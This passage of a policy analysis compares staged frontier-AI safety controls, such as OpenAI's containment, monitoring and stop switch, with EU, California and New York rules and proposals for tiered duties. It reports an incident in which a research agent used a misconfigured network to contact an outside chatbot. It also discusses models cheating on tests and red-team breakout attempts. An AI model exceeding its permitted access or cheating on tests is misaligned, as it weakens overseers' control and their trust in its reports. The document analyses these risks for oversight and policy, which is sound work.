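A company can also set controls according to what it is doing with a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards need a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how the protections change between stages.

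During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Being strict makes sense at this stage because the model hasn't finished its safety training, researchers may run it on a much larger scale than any customer would, and it takes huge numbers of actions that no person looks at. In one project, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem.

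Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing this use, it tests the model's alignment and how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes "I'll cheat on this test" in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing anything. After release, OpenAI also has to deal with customers who want to do harm, so it adds investigations that can connect suspicious activity across several accounts.

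The controls differ in how much they depend on capability.

| Control | Stage | Which models does it cover? |
|---|---|---|
| A central switch that stops output within 35 seconds of an order | Research | Research work generally, with an automatic stop for frontier models if the switch itself fails |
| Training without internet access | Research | Frontier models |
| Monitoring of everything the model produces | Research and internal deployment | Frontier models |
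| Tests of alignment and ease of monitoring | Before internal deployment | Frontier models leaving containment |
| A published report on abilities and safety | External deployment | Frontier models |
| Testing by outside organisations | Before external deployment | Only the most capable models |

Most of these controls apply whether or not a model has reached High or Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This closes much of the gap that left testing less protected than release. But "frontier" is itself a capability threshold, though a fairly low one, and OpenAI could misjudge whether a model meets it.

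In the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training, an agent working on a search task used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. The 35-second switch shortens only the time between the order to stop and the stop itself. OpenAI's system now also stops the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, without waiting for someone to decide.

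The move to internal deployment may be the weakest point. OpenAI doesn't trust alignment enough to rely on it during research, but relies on it more heavily when the model gains access to the company's own systems. The review between the stages therefore has to justify a good deal of trust, and OpenAI conducts it internally. Monitoring continues, but a model that can write to the source code could do lasting damage before anyone responds.

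The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now appear while companies are still developing their models. The institute wants to help write best practice that could later become technical standards. It isn't seeking to impose requirements, so any British company that disagrees with the best practice could ignore it.

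### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU AI Act comes closest to ranking AI by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. It sets heavy duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, and lighter ones for systems such as chatbots, which must tell people they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry almost no duties. A simple statistical model that ranks job applicants can therefore face stricter rules than a far more capable model that writes birthday cards, just as a paper cutter can need more reliable protection than an advanced robot.

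One duty did apply to nearly everyone. From February 2025, organisations that supplied or used AI at work had to make sure their staff understood it well enough. That November, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage AI training for staff, so even a very mild universal requirement proved hard to defend.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which no list of uses can cover. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. If a model passes the act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the developer normally also has to test it, reduce "systemic" risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can apply these extra duties to a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue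 that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, but its safety chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. Companies that follow the safety chapter assess risks during development as well as at release.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Every developer of a covered model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. These larger developers must also publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

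Suppose two companies train equally capable models with 2 × 10²⁶ operations each. One has revenue of $600 million and the other $400 million. Under SB 53, only the first has to publish a safety framework, although the models are equally dangerous. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford the paperwork, but it doesn't measure risk. A third company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under SB 53, though the EU would presume its model posed a systemic risk.

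Fixed computing thresholds also cover less as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then in two years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The new model would be far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and the amended law drops the ban. It resembles California's law and places its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

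| Rules | What decides how strict they are? | What is the minimum? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for uses of AI | The use | Almost nothing for ordinary uses | Bans apply. EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone most high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Mainly computing power | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Duties apply, and since August the Commission has been able to fine companies |
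| SB 53 | Computing power, then revenue | Basic information and incident reports, for models above the threshold | Applies |
| RAISE Act | Computing power and revenue | Nothing for models below the threshold | Applies from January 2027 |

None of these laws imposes a substantial safety duty on every AI system. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes a more modest purpose for California's SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which officials can check and use to write better rules. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. The approach makes sense if the evidence arrives before a disaster and the state has enough experts to assess it.

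### Amodei's principles and the regulatory ladder

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something much stronger in November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five parts of the proposed law:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
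2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors.
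5. The law moderates how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three would apply to all frontier models, whatever dangerous abilities tests had found. The government could also act before release, which matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. The waiting period depends partly on capability, since it would cover only significantly more capable models. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period, but that may be too short to reveal a subtle problem.

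Amodei wants a law mainly because one careless company can endanger everyone, even if the others are careful. A law would address a weakness of voluntary frameworks, which all allow for rivals' behaviour in some way. The power to block models could be abused, so Amodei would subject it to a defined administrative process. Stanton quotes a public affairs professor who expects the Trump administration to veto any such law, though another academic thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

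Amodei's plan would still exempt smaller models. A tiered system of regulation would start lower, with a few basic duties for everyone at the bottom level. Each higher level would add duties and keep those from the levels below. A machine mistakenly placed too low would then miss only some of its safeguards, whereas it could miss all of them under capability thresholds with no requirements beneath them.

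*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and match each level with required safeguards. It takes nuclear facilities and biosafety laboratories as its models. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards. Putting officials in charge of the levels would stop companies from grading themselves. But the proposal sets a six-month deadline for publishing the levels, which is very little time to settle questions that Anthropic couldn't settle in more than two years.

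OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for starting now with safeguards that most people already agree on and adding stronger rules as capabilities increase. It also calls on governments to require developers, the companies that host models, the businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. That duty depends on who controls a system, so it could cover a small business with an ordinary chatbot as well as OpenAI.

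### What would universal duties cost?

Some costs grow with the size of the project. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warns that OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring will squeeze profits and make it harder for new companies to compete. Fixed costs are worse for small developers. A $500,000 outside safety review would add 0.05% to the cost of a $1 billion training project and 50% to the cost of a $1 million one. A law requiring such a review for every model would stop many harmless projects and barely affect the largest companies.

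Universal duties also take up regulators' time. Suppose a regulator gets 20 serious incident reports a year from a handful of frontier companies, then extends the same duty to 10,000 small businesses, which each send two reports a year about trivial faults. If its staff can read 50 reports a day, they will need 400 working days to read one year's reports, and the 20 serious ones could be anywhere among them. Ziosi lists sorting incident reports among the choices that will affect how well California's law works. Separate deadlines for serious and minor cases, like those for US crash reports, would help.

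Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers normally demand full assurance only where the possible harm is bad enough that it has to be rare. A common floor can respect this if the duties on it are cheap and the expensive versions come in only as the possible harm increases. One version might look like this:

| Duty | Every AI system | Added when a failure could seriously hurt people |
|---|---|---|
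| Explain why it is safe enough | A few sentences | A full safety case, with an independent review |
| Be able to stop it | A switch that someone has tried | Automatic stops, tested by people or models trying to defeat them |
| Keep records | A simple log, if it can take actions | Continuous monitoring, with someone ready to respond |
| Report problems | Serious harm | Near misses too |
| Reassess after changes | A note of what changed | New tests before it gets new tools or access |

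The photograph sorter would need perhaps an hour of work. The refund agent would need its log and short safety case. It would probably need nothing from the last column as long as the payment limits held. A hospital's drug-ordering system would need everything in the table, even if it were no more capable than the refund agent.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* applies a similar idea to companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced. Its template starts with cheap preliminary tests, sets thresholds below the point of real hazard, and adds further measures for frontier models. A small developer could adopt the early steps without hiring a security department.

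Someone still has to decide which systems belong in the last column, and will sometimes make mistakes. Machine builders face the same problem when they choose an integrity level. Minimum requirements at every level make these mistakes easier to discover, because a system in the wrong column still has a log and a working off switch. A rule requiring basic monitoring of any model that could use tools would have covered the research model that OpenAI underestimated in July 2026.
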